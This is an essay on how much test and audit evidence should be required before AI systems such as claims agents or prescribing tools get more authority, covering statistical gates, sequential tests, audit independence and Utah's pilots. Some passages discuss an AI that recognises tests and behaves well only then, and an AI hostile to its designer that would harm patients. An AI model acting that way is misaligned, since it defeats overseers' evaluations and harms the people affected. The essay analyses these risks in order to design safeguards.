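Utah could have required 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is below 2%, which would mean allowing only one disagreement in 250 requests. The chance of accepting a system with a true rate of 2% would fall from 44% to 4%, but the gate would then refuse 71% of systems with a true rate of 1%. If the number of cases is fixed, a regulator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. More cases reduce both. With 1,000 requests and 12 disagreements allowed, the gate still stops 96% of systems with a true rate of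 2%, and it refuses only 21% of those with a true rate of 1%. With 2,000 requests and 29 disagreements allowed, those false refusals fall to about 2%.

The extra 1,750 requests take up physicians' time and keep patients waiting, so the larger gate isn't always better. If physicians will keep reviewing every renewal afterwards, a false acceptance does limited harm and 250 requests may be enough. Designers should publish a gate's pass probabilities along with its pass mark, because "98% agreement" could describe several very different tests.

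### Looking at the results more than once

All these figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of cases in advance and judges the result once. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and stop testing when they like them.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates how repeated checking increases false alarms. A tester tosses a fair coin up to 200 times and checks for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, each time with a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Across the five checks, the tester got a false alarm in 16.5% of runs. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who checks after every toss and keeps tossing indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

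Retaking a gate has the same effect as a vendor's repeated tries. For a system with a true disagreement rate of 3%, three fresh attempts at Legion's gate would raise the chance of passing from 13% to 34%.

This problem has a complete remedy, a sequential test, which allows the tester to look after every case. The statistician Abraham Wald published the basic method in 1945. For the claims agent it would work as follows:

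1. Before testing, choose a failure rate that would be good and one that would be bad, here 0.5% and 3%.
2. Start with a score of 1.
3. After each correct claim, multiply the score by 0.995 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.026. After each error, multiply it by 0.005 ÷ 0.03, or one sixth.
4. Pass the agent if the score reaches 20. Fail it if the score drops to 0.1. Otherwise test another claim.

The score is how many times more likely a good agent is to produce the record than a bad one. For a bad agent, the average multiplier is exactly 1, since 0.97 × (0.995 ÷ 0.97) + 0.03 × (0.005 ÷ 0.03) = 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Such a gambler, starting with $1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. A bad agent therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, no matter when the insurer checks the score. By the same reasoning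 in reverse, a good agent has at most a 10% chance of failing.

An agent with no errors passes after 118 claims, and each error means it must get about 70 more claims right. On average, a good agent would pass or fail after roughly 165 claims and a bad one after roughly 95. A fixed-length test with similar error rates needs about 260. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a larger reduction in testing, of 78%, from using Wald's method to check whether AI agents had got worse after an update.

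If an agent's failure rate lies between the two chosen values, the test may run for a long time without reaching a verdict. The insurer should therefore set a maximum number of claims and be willing to call the result inconclusive. Bhardwaj's software includes this as a third verdict alongside pass and fail. The insurer must also choose the bad rate carefully. The test above rules out a failure rate of 3%, but the insurer's limit is 1%. With 1% as the bad rate and 0.3% as the good one, an agent would need at least 426 claims to pass, even if it made no errors.

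Sequential methods can also bound the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. A developer may care more about this chance than about known faults, which it can often fix. The Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of cases. If the claims agent made 12 kinds of error exactly once each in 10,000 claims, the chance of a new kind on the next claim is about 0.12%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than a simple Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

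### Clustered errors, new versions and untypical cases

The formulas also assume that each test case gives independent evidence of how the current system performs its real job. This assumption can fail for several reasons.

**Clustered errors.** A thousand food claims might come from only ten storms, with 100 claims from each. If the agent misreads the weather data for one storm, it may get all 100 of that storm's claims wrong. With a correlation of 0.05 between claims from the same storm, the 1,000 claims count as only 1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 168 independent ones. If the test finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 1.8% instead of 0.3%. The remedy is to test fewer claims from each of many storms. If that is impossible, the tester can include the clustering in the calculation, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022)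 does by treating the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

Strictly, testing starts again from zero when a system is changed, although people naturally want to count the old version's record. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how many miles a new version of a self-driving car needs if that record is counted. In their example, 69 million miles without a death are enough to approve the first version. An assessor who is 99% sure that the second version is no worse still needs about 19 million more miles. One who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million. That is more than the first version needed, because the assessor had good engineering reasons to trust the first version before its road test, but has only the weaker belief that the second is probably no worse.

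**Unrepresentative test cases.** Suppose the agent gets 0.4% of simple claims wrong and 4% of complicated ones. If nine in ten test claims are simple, it will fail 0.76% of the time in the test. If six in ten real claims are simple, it will fail 1.84% of the time in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the usual correction, weighting each class of test cases by how often it will occur in use. Li and colleagues extend their bound in a similar way. Weighting cannot correct for a class that the test left out, and if the test contained few complicated claims, the corrected figure will be very uncertain.

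An auditor may also choose hard cases. Zhou and colleagues show that such an audit can sometimes reach a sound conclusion with as few as 20 cases, but the conclusion is about whether the system has a serious weak spot, not its average failure rate. A pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a serious weak spot, so it is weak evidence if the auditor is bad at finding them.

Statistics cannot solve the problem of an agent that behaves differently under test. Suppose the insurer sees a 5% chance that its agent can recognise a test and behaves well only then, a 57% chance that it is simply good, and a 38% chance that it is simply bad. A long run of correct answers rules out the simply bad agent. The chance of a deceptive one then rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.62, or 8%, and further tests cannot lower it. Kaur argues more generally that if a model infers it is being tested and then decides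 how to act, the results can reveal no more than that decision does. Testers can make tests harder to recognise or check a random sample of real decisions, but neither is a guarantee against a system that notices the difference.

### Catastrophes too rare to test for

Kaur compared the sizes of eight safety test sets with the sample sizes needed to draw statistical conclusions. The sets were large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, can rule out a harm rate of 1%, which takes only 299 clean results. It can barely distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because a model with the higher rate would pass all 520 tests 77% as often as a model with the lower rate.

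More targeted tests need fewer cases. If a skilled attacker could break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed attack would be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts are about those two rates. However, Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure them for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement did not help much. For six experimental programs, finding the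 last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, then

chance of s more hours without failure = t ÷ (t + s)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. To claim an even chance that it will last a billion hours, testers must first watch it run for a billion hours without failing. Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so targets like this are not absurdly strict.

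*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much testing is enough for self-driving cars, using American drivers' rates of 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human one, if it has no failures at all | 275 million | 1.6 million |
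| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| The car's rate is 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 65 million |

A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles nearly reach the first figure, but Waymo drove them while running a taxi service, so most of that evidence came too late to inform the decision to start the service.

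Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, a system that makes few decisions and can be tested much faster than it works. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. Many AI agents that make administrative decisions are closer to this exception than to a flight computer. An insurer, for example, can run 30,000 old claims through its agent in parallel. Deciding which answers were wrong takes longer than running the tests, as Butler and Finelli warned it can.

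### Adding other evidence to the tests

Since testing alone cannot show that catastrophes are rare enough, people who approve such systems have to rely on something else as well.

#### Evidence about the design

Engineers trust a new bridge before any traffic has crossed it because it follows a well-understood theory and is built stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini accept that simple designs and small changes to proven ones justify some confidence in software too, but they doubt that this confidence can be very high. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft. A mathematical proof can justify more confidence, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings,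 which may differ from the real ones.

#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine this partial confidence with test results. Ordinary Bayesian methods require an assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which nobody really knows. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low target ε. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. After n cases without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the rate is no higher than p:

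confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, any system that misses the required rate p misses it only slightly, because small shortfalls are the hardest to detect by testing.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's cars, with a target 100 times safer than human drivers. The claims agent in the table is invented. Its insurer wants to show that serious errors affect at most 1 claim in 1,000, and the design target is 1 in 100,000.

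| Confidence before testing that the design meets its target | Miles without a death, to match human drivers | Claims without a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | About 750 |
| 50% | 273 million | About 3,000 |
| 10% | 476 million | About 5,200 |

At 50%, the number of test cases needed is almost the same as under the rule of three. Strong evidence about the design cuts that number by three quarters, and weak evidence nearly doubles it.

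The method depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90% prior confidence. A carmaker might justify it with a simple, separately verified backup system that stops the car safely, but the insurer could not justify it merely because the agent uses a well-known model. The method also loses its advantage once failures occur. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with 43 deaths, a 90% prior confidence leads to a requirement of 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the classical method. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the design target, because the assessor stated no belief about failure rates below that target.

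Even this method can overestimate reliability when records are poor. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a car's safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that a failure happened, not which kind, an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail may still claim too much. An insurer should record whether each error was a wrongful refusal or an overpayment.

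#### Near misses

Less serious events happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) replied to Kalra and Paddock's figures by proposing to count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal, and a hundred cars could drive the necessary million miles or so in a year.

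Bishop's test works if crashes lead to deaths as often as they do with human drivers, about once in 170 reported crashes. A robotaxi that crashed half as often but at much higher speed could pass the test and still kill more people. Near misses are therefore better for finding a problem early than for proving that none exists. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn against basing safety claims on a decline in how often human drivers have to take over from a self-driving car, though they consider the trend useful for planning.

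#### Limits on what the system can do

An organisation can also limit the damage from failures it cannot rule out. After 30,000 tests without a mistake, the claims agent could still make 100 mistakes in a million claims. If a separate program blocks every payout above $500, those mistakes can cost the insurer at most $50,000 in wrong payouts. The block doesn't protect customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, so refusals need their own safeguard, such as automatic referral to an employee for review.

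Limits on an AI system can also let the same test results justify more use of it. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, such as an AI agent setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure in real use, these results give 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 10 attempts at individual steps. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the same assurance covers at least 169 attempts. This assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, which the test cannot check. An operator who can reliably erase an agent's progress after each failure could therefore allow it many more attempts without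 running more tests.

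## Setting the evidence required for each level of authority

So far the insurer has assumed a limit of one wrong claim in a hundred for its agent. An organisation can derive such a limit from the costs of its present process. It then has to decide what evidence would convince it that the system meets the limit.

### When dropping human review pays

Suppose an employee decides every claim of a certain kind. This costs c per claim in staff time, a share h of the decisions are wrong, and each wrong decision causes an average loss of L. An agent acting alone would need no staff time but would get a share u of the claims wrong. The expected costs per claim are:

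employee: c + h × L

agent alone: u × L

The agent alone is cheaper if

u < h + c ÷ L

If employees get 1% of claims wrong, a review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $1,000 (invented figures, like those in the table), the break-even failure rate is 1% + $5/$1,000, or 1.5%. About 200 test claims without a failure would bring the upper bound on the agent's failure rate down to that level.

| Human failure rate | Loss per failure | Break-even rate | Failure-free cases needed |
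|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | 6% | About 50 |
| 1% | $1,000 | 1.5% | About 200 |
| 1% | $100,000 | 1.005% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 0.6% | About 500 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | 0.105% | About 2,900 |

A larger loss per failure lowers the limit on the AI system's failure rate, but never below the human failure rate. When a failure costs $100,000, saving $5 on a review hardly matters, so the limit depends almost entirely on how often people get the same decision wrong. An organisation that wants to automate high-stakes decisions therefore has to measure its own staff's failure rate first.

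The rule assumes that a failure costs the same whether an agent or an employee causes it. An agent's failures may cost more, because a software fault can repeat one mistake in every claim from a storm before anybody notices. If the agent's failures cost twice as much as an employee's, the break-even rate in the main example falls from 1.5% to 0.75%.

The human rate h must also describe the whole current process. If the agent already prepares the decisions and an employee catches 70% of its errors, 0.3 × u of the claims go wrong today. The break-even condition becomes 0.7 × u < 0.5%, so the agent's failure rate must be below about 0.7%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would be good enough to replace an unaided employee but would still need its reviewer.

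Azevedo argues for the same reason that authority should depend on an agent's uncorrected success rate, and gives a formula for how much review a weaker agent needs. If the organisation will tolerate a failure rate of t and reviewers catch a share k of the errors they see, then

share of cases to review = (u − t) ÷ (u × k)

If reviewers catch 70% of errors, they need to review 48% of an agent's cases to cut its failure rate from 1.5% to 1%. For an agent that fails 4% of the time, the required share is 107%, so these reviewers could not reach the 1% target even by checking every case. This calculation assumes that reviewers can correct an error before it does harm.

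### When the evidence may be false

Let w be the chance that the evidence is false as stated, and v the failure rate the agent would then have. The rate to compare with the limit is the average of the two possibilities:

working rate = (1 − w) × u + w × v

Suppose tests put the agent's failure rate at 0.5%, and the insurer thinks it would be 10% if the test results were false. With a 10% chance of false evidence, the working rate is 0.45% + 1%, or 1.45%, which only just meets the 1.5% limit. If that chance is 1%, the working rate is about 0.6%.

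More tests by the same vendor can reduce u but not w, so the working rate would stay above w × v, which is 1% in the first case. If the limit were 0.6%, the insurer could not meet it with more of these tests. It would have to reduce w through better verification, or reduce v by limiting how badly the agent could do if the evidence were false.

Rearranging the formula gives the most doubt that a limit allows:

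largest acceptable w = (limit − u) ÷ (v − u)

This is 10.5% for a limit of 1.5% and 1.1% for a limit of 0.6%, so a stricter limit on failures also requires a much more thorough check of the evidence.

These calculations are illustrative, since nobody can measure w for a particular vendor, and v is just as hard to estimate. When the insurer first doubted its vendor's file, it returned to its earlier estimate of a 40% chance of a bad agent, which implies an average failure rate of only 1.5%. If v is 1.5%, even a 30% chance of false evidence gives a working rate of 0.8%. For a vendor that misstates its results, 1.5% is probably too low, but 10% may be too high. It is therefore sensible to try several values in the formula and see whether the decision changes.

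### How much checking is worth paying for

Brundage and colleagues mostly leave the choice of assurance level open, but they recommend lower levels where an audit error would do less harm, and higher ones where people are more worried about a risk or companies have strong incentives to cut corners. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit of a frontier AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

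The break-even example shows how a buyer could make that choice. Suppose a $1 million audit would expose false evidence 91% of the time, so a clean result would reduce w from 10% to about 1%. If the evidence is false, each claim left to the agent costs $100 in expected losses, compared with $15 when employees decide. The audit therefore saves an average of 0.10 × 0.91 × $85, or $7.73, per claim, and pays for itself after about 130,000 claims.

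That calculation assumes that the insurer would never notice the problem itself. If it noticed a 10% failure rate after 1,000 claims and stopped using the system, false evidence would cost it $85,000. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of only $8,500, so a $1 million audit would be a waste of money. Verification before use is most valuable when failures go unnoticed, as wrongful refusals often do, or cannot be undone.

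### Matching evidence to authority

The evidence required should therefore depend on the level of authority, the size of the losses and whether anyone can reverse them. The table gives one reasonable set of requirements. A food claim would belong in the first column, a refused mortgage in the second and a dangerous prescription in the third.

| Level of authority | Small losses, easy to reverse | Large losses, reversible | Severe losses, irreversible |
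|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reported evidence | Reported evidence with raw data | Audit with limited assurance |
| Act after approval | Reported evidence | Audit with limited assurance | Audit with reasonable assurance, plus a measurement of how many errors reviewers catch |
| Act, every case reviewed | Reported evidence from a preregistered test | Audit with reasonable assurance | Same as acting alone |
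| Act, a sample reviewed | Preregistered test with raw data, or audit with limited assurance | Audit with reasonable assurance, using records the vendor cannot alter | Same as acting alone |
| Act alone | Audit with reasonable assurance | The same, by an auditor the vendor did not choose, plus a test by the organisation itself | Regulator-verified tests, strong evidence about the design, and outside limits on the damage |

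In the lower three rows, the upper bound on the failure rate must also be below the break-even rate. The requirement in the third column is the same for those rows because review after an irreversible failure comes too late. A physician who checks a prescription renewal the day after the patient took a dangerous dose can protect only later patients. If an organisation cannot get the evidence in the bottom right cell, it should continue to require a person's approval.

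### Published schemes

Other proposals also match evidence to stakes but measure different things. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) ranks evidence in five levels: (1) the developer's lab tests and anecdotes, (2) simulations and tests on past cases, (3) an independent audit, (4) a monitored field trial, and (5) certification with continuing review.

| Stakes | Examples | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Low and reversible | Product recommendations | 1 or 2 |
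| Medium and reversible | Customer service triage | 2 or 3 |
| High and partly reversible | Screening of job applicants | 3, plus a pilot at level 4 |
| High and hard to reverse | Welfare eligibility, police alerts | 4, then 5 |

For an AI system that screens job applicants, the paper suggests a six-month pilot in two business units. The employer would pause the system if the selection rate for any group of applicants fell below an agreed level for two weeks in a row.

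The ladder is easy to use, but it combines two different questions in one ranking. Levels 3 and 5 describe who checked the system, while levels 1, 2 and 4 describe how it was tested. A vendor could run its own field trial and claim level 4 with only reported evidence. The ladder also has no separate scale for authority. It puts police alerts in the top category even though an alert only advises. That seems right in practice, because police in Detroit arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, mainly on the strength of a false facial recognition match. The officers formally made the decision, but they treated the match as a fact.

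#### Minimum grades for independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander set minimums for an audit's independence, using separate scales for control, technology and records. An audit needs at least 1 on each scale for a low-risk system and at least 2 on each for a high-risk one. For a safety-critical system, it needs at least 3 for control, 2 for technology and 3 for records.

They call these minimums placeholders, and their own model shows that fixed minimums cannot account for a strength on one scale making up for a weakness on another. In the model, an external firm graded 2, 3, 2 finds and reports 77.3% of hidden instructions but fails the safety-critical minimum, while an audit that exactly meets that minimum finds only 50.9%.

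The ranking also depends on the threat. If the company might fabricate records before locking them in, then under the model an audit with a records grade below 3 offers no protection, even if it meets the high-risk minimum. A buyer should therefore decide which kind of deception worries it most and then check which grade would stop it.

#### IEC 61508

Engineers have long required assessors to be more independent when a system is more dangerous. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It sorts these systems into four safety integrity levels, each allowing about a tenth as many dangerous failures as the one below. A draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), has one table that sets the assessor's minimum independence by safety integrity level for the design and software, and another that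 sets it by the severity of an accident for other stages of the work. Both tables require more independence when the danger is greater.

| Safety integrity level | Typical accident, in the table based on severity | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | A separate person |
| 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | A separate person or department |
| 3 | Several deaths | A separate department or organisation |
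| 4 | Very many deaths | A separate organisation |

Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, which quotes the 2010 edition, explains that the highest level in a system determines how independent the assessor must be, so one very dangerous function means the whole system needs a more independent assessor. Likewise, an AI agent that mostly answers questions but can also transfer money should have an assessor independent enough to assess the transfers.

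According to Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required...*, a company may use an in-house body as the separate organisation if that body has the right skills and its management and resources are separate from the developers'. Ghanem and Al-Bander would not give such a body the score of 2 for control that a high-risk system needs. The stricter rule seems better for AI companies, where the same executives ultimately control both teams and may badly want to launch a product.

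According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), the assessment must take place before the hazard exists, and the plan must include how to repeat it after changes. The assessor judges whether the safety requirements are adequate as well as whether the system meets them. Checking the requirements matters because, according to the association, errors in specifications caused almost half of past serious incidents. Some operators schedule only one assessment, just before start-up, when it is too late to prevent wasted work. An organisation that first thinks about evidence when its AI system is ready to launch has the same problem, and will also be strongly tempted to set a limit that the system already meets.

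### Dixon's model of shared authority

Fixed requirements are simple, but they do not say how authority should change when a system's reliability keeps changing. Dixon models this with the weight α, which divides authority between the AI's recommendation and that of a validated reference process. At each step, the model chooses from a list of possible weights the one with the highest expected value, including effects on later decisions. It subtracts penalties for risk, for departing from the reference and for the cost of intervening. One more penalty, λ × α × BaR, covers doubt about present conditions, where "Belief-at-Risk" is

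BaR = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the organisation is about those conditions, D how much its beliefs have just shifted, and C the loss it expects. Because the penalty includes α, uncertainty adds nothing to it while the AI has no authority. Leaving aside the other penalties and later effects, the AI should get more weight only if its expected gain over the reference exceeds λ × BaR. The organisation sets λ, and a higher value makes it more cautious without any change to the AI.

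Dixon simulated an investment portfolio 500 times with each of four kinds of AI. The table gives average annual growth.

| Simulated AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The model protected the portfolio well when a fragile AI failed, but that protection limited it to only a third of the extra growth that a perfect AI offered. When the AI was bad, ignoring it altogether would have been better.

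In another set of simulations, Dixon compared the model with five simpler rules, using a score that rewards useful AI advice and penalises risky delegation. The model scored higher than all five when the AI was fragile, improving or high-quality. When the AI was persistently poor, the model scored slightly lower than "Bayesian shrinkage", a rule that quickly moves authority back to the reference. Dixon concludes that organisations do not need complex methods just to reject an AI that is consistently poor.

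The comparison favours the model because Dixon designed it to pursue much the same goals that the score rewards. On investment performance alone, the model only tied for the best average rank with a rule based on a threshold for the AI's confidence. The method is also hard to apply to decisions whose results take years to appear, since the organisation would have little to learn from in the meantime.

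### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

Learning from results, as in Dixon's model, is little help if an AI behaves well until it has enough authority to do damage. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares the designer's goal or wants the opposite. In their main example, the AI chooses which patients receive a treatment. Each patient helped counts as +1, each patient harmed as −1, and each untreated patient as 0.

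As safeguards, the designer can fix the share of patients the AI treats and limit how much the AI's information reveals about who will benefit. The designer then weighs the best case, in which the AI is friendly and the information is as useful as possible, against the worst case, in which a hostile AI uses that information to do harm.

Of 900 patients, suppose 400 would benefit from treatment. If an AI has unlimited information and must treat 400 patients, a friendly AI helps 400 and a hostile AI harms 400. A designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case would score this arrangement at (5/8 × −400) + (3/8 × 400), or −100. Treating nobody would be better because it scores 0.

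Now suppose the designer gives the AI only information that cannot identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit, and has it treat 150 patients. A friendly AI could still help all 150. A hostile one would help at least 50 and harm at most 100, for a total of −50 at worst. The score rises to +25, so delegation is worthwhile.

A cap on the number of treatments does not achieve this by itself. If the AI has unlimited information, a cap allows as much loss in the worst case as benefit in the best. Limiting the AI's information can improve this trade-off, and the best limits are one-sided. If a treatment usually doesn't help, the AI should have information that identifies patients who would clearly benefit, but less that identifies those the treatment would clearly harm.

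Fudenberg and Liang also show that, if benefits and harms are equally large, delegation should start with groups in which close to half of the patients would benefit. In their example, the success rate is 4/9 for patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 for those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 for the oldest. A designer who becomes more cautious withdraws the AI from the oldest group first and the youngest last. Limits on information offer little protection when only one patient in ten benefits, because even a random choice of patients does mostly harm.

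The limit on information is the hardest part to apply. A hospital can withhold a blood test, but it can't easily know what a capable AI might infer from a patient's notes. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such limits from real data. In their model, the AI is either entirely friendly or entirely hostile, and the designer decides only once, with no chance to learn from the results. Still, the model offers protection that doesn't depend on the AI revealing its intentions in a test.

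### Objections to evidence thresholds

#### Waiting for evidence costs lives

Suppose physicians make 10,000 decisions a month and get 1% wrong, while an AI system appears to get 0.5% wrong. If the 0.5% figure is right, each month of waiting causes 50 avoidable failures. If the real rate is 10%, each month of use causes 900 extra failures. Starting at once is therefore better only if the chance that the real rate is 10% is below about 5%.

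The case for starting is much stronger when the hospital can detect failures quickly. If an audit would take six months and the hospital would notice a 10% failure rate within a week, waiting leads to 300 extra failures when the evidence is true, and starting leads to about 210 when it is false. Starting is then better on average even with a 50% chance that the evidence is false, although few hospitals would accept that risk to their patients.

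*The Evidence Ladder* replies that requirements should rise with the stakes, that medicine and aviation already work in stages, and that rushed systems cause scandals that set adoption back. The comparison with medicine is not decisive, because people make the same complaint about slow drug approvals. A better reply is that lower levels of authority need less evidence, so the AI can advise physicians during the audit, and patients get part of the benefit while someone still checks each decision. The objection remains strong where there is no physician to advise, since the alternative to the AI may be no care at all.

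#### Vendors will game the threshold

A vendor that knows the pass mark can aim to just meet it, much as pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. *The Evidence Ladder* suggests surprise audits, changing test cases, and independent evaluators. These measures help, and a buyer can also treat a barely passing result as a reason to raise w.

Organisations can also game the requirement by understating the stakes. An insurer that wants to automate quickly could call a large loss a medium one, or use a low figure for L, which would reduce the evidence required without changing any test results. Someone outside the project should therefore choose the category and the loss figure before the results arrive. Removing the thresholds would not stop the gaming, because a manager with no written limit can accept whatever evidence the vendor provides.

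#### The numbers hide value judgements

The break-even rule depends heavily on a judgment about whose losses to count. A wrongly refused claim may save the insurer money unless the customer complains. If the insurer counts $50 for its own trouble instead of $1,000 for the harm to the customer, the break-even rate rises from 1.5% to 11%.

Averages can hide judgements too. An agent that fails 1% of the time overall might fail 0.5% of the time for 90% of customers and 5.5% of the time for the other 10%. *The Evidence Ladder* includes, at every level, the question of whose lives the evidence covers. It gives the example of the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades during the pandemic, which lowered the grades of many students from less advantaged schools until public anger forced a reversal.

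A manager who calls an agent "good enough" without using numbers still makes all of these judgements, but without stating them. The best answer is to publish the loss figure and who chose it, show how the limit changes with other figures, and set a limit for each affected group as well as for the average. Some harms, such as humiliation, will still be hard to express in dollars, and an organisation can handle those with a separate rule instead of an invented dollar figure.

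#### Some decisions should stay human

*The Evidence Ladder* argues that an AI system should have to earn the authority to judge people with evidence. A more radical view is that no evidence would be enough for certain decisions, such as sending someone to prison or taking a child from its parents. The people affected may be owed a hearing before someone who can understand them, give reasons and answer for the result. A criminal sentence may also have no agreed correct answer, and without one nobody can calculate a failure rate.

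The best reply is that human decisions also harm people. Someone imprisoned for years because a tired judge misread the file might have preferred a more accurate AI system. Keeping a person formally in charge may not help if that person approves whatever the AI recommends.

Evidence of accuracy can justify replacing a human decision-maker when accuracy is the main reason for wanting one. It isn't enough when the person affected is also owed a hearing by a human, which even a perfectly accurate system wouldn't provide. A court could let an AI find errors in the file and still require the judge to hear the defendant and write the reasons. Legislatures and courts should settle which decisions require a human hearing before anyone compares failure rates, since the answer doesn't depend on those rates.

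## Widening authority in stages and withdrawing it

An organisation can give an AI system little authority at first and widen it as evidence comes in from real cases. It also needs a way to reduce it again. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes drugs. The state has agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against several companies for a year at a time, and physicians check fewer of the AI's decisions at each stage.

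### Three pilots and their gates

In the table, Doctronic's stages come from its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Legion Health's come from a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health began on 5 October 2026 with an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne. Nolla Health's stages come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

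| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Prescribes eight acne treatments for the skin |
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
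| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% each month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure reported |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. According to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, the agreement requires two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, which lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews, followed by weekly sampling.

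Only Legion has gates with pass marks fixed in advance. Its second gate allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, but a system that passes could still have a true disagreement rate of 1.6%. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark, so the company and the state can decide whether a result is good enough after seeing it.

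It is also unclear whether Doctronic's 250 refers to patients, as in the agreement, or to prescriptions in each class of drug, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviews. It would also be much safer, because the list has about 190 drugs. If 250 patients each renew one drug, each drug comes up little more than once on average, so physicians could finish the first stage having seen almost no renewals of a particular blood thinner.

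Nolla's shorter first stage is easier to defend. After a hundred correct prescriptions, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, but the likely side effects of an acne cream are redness, dryness and peeling.

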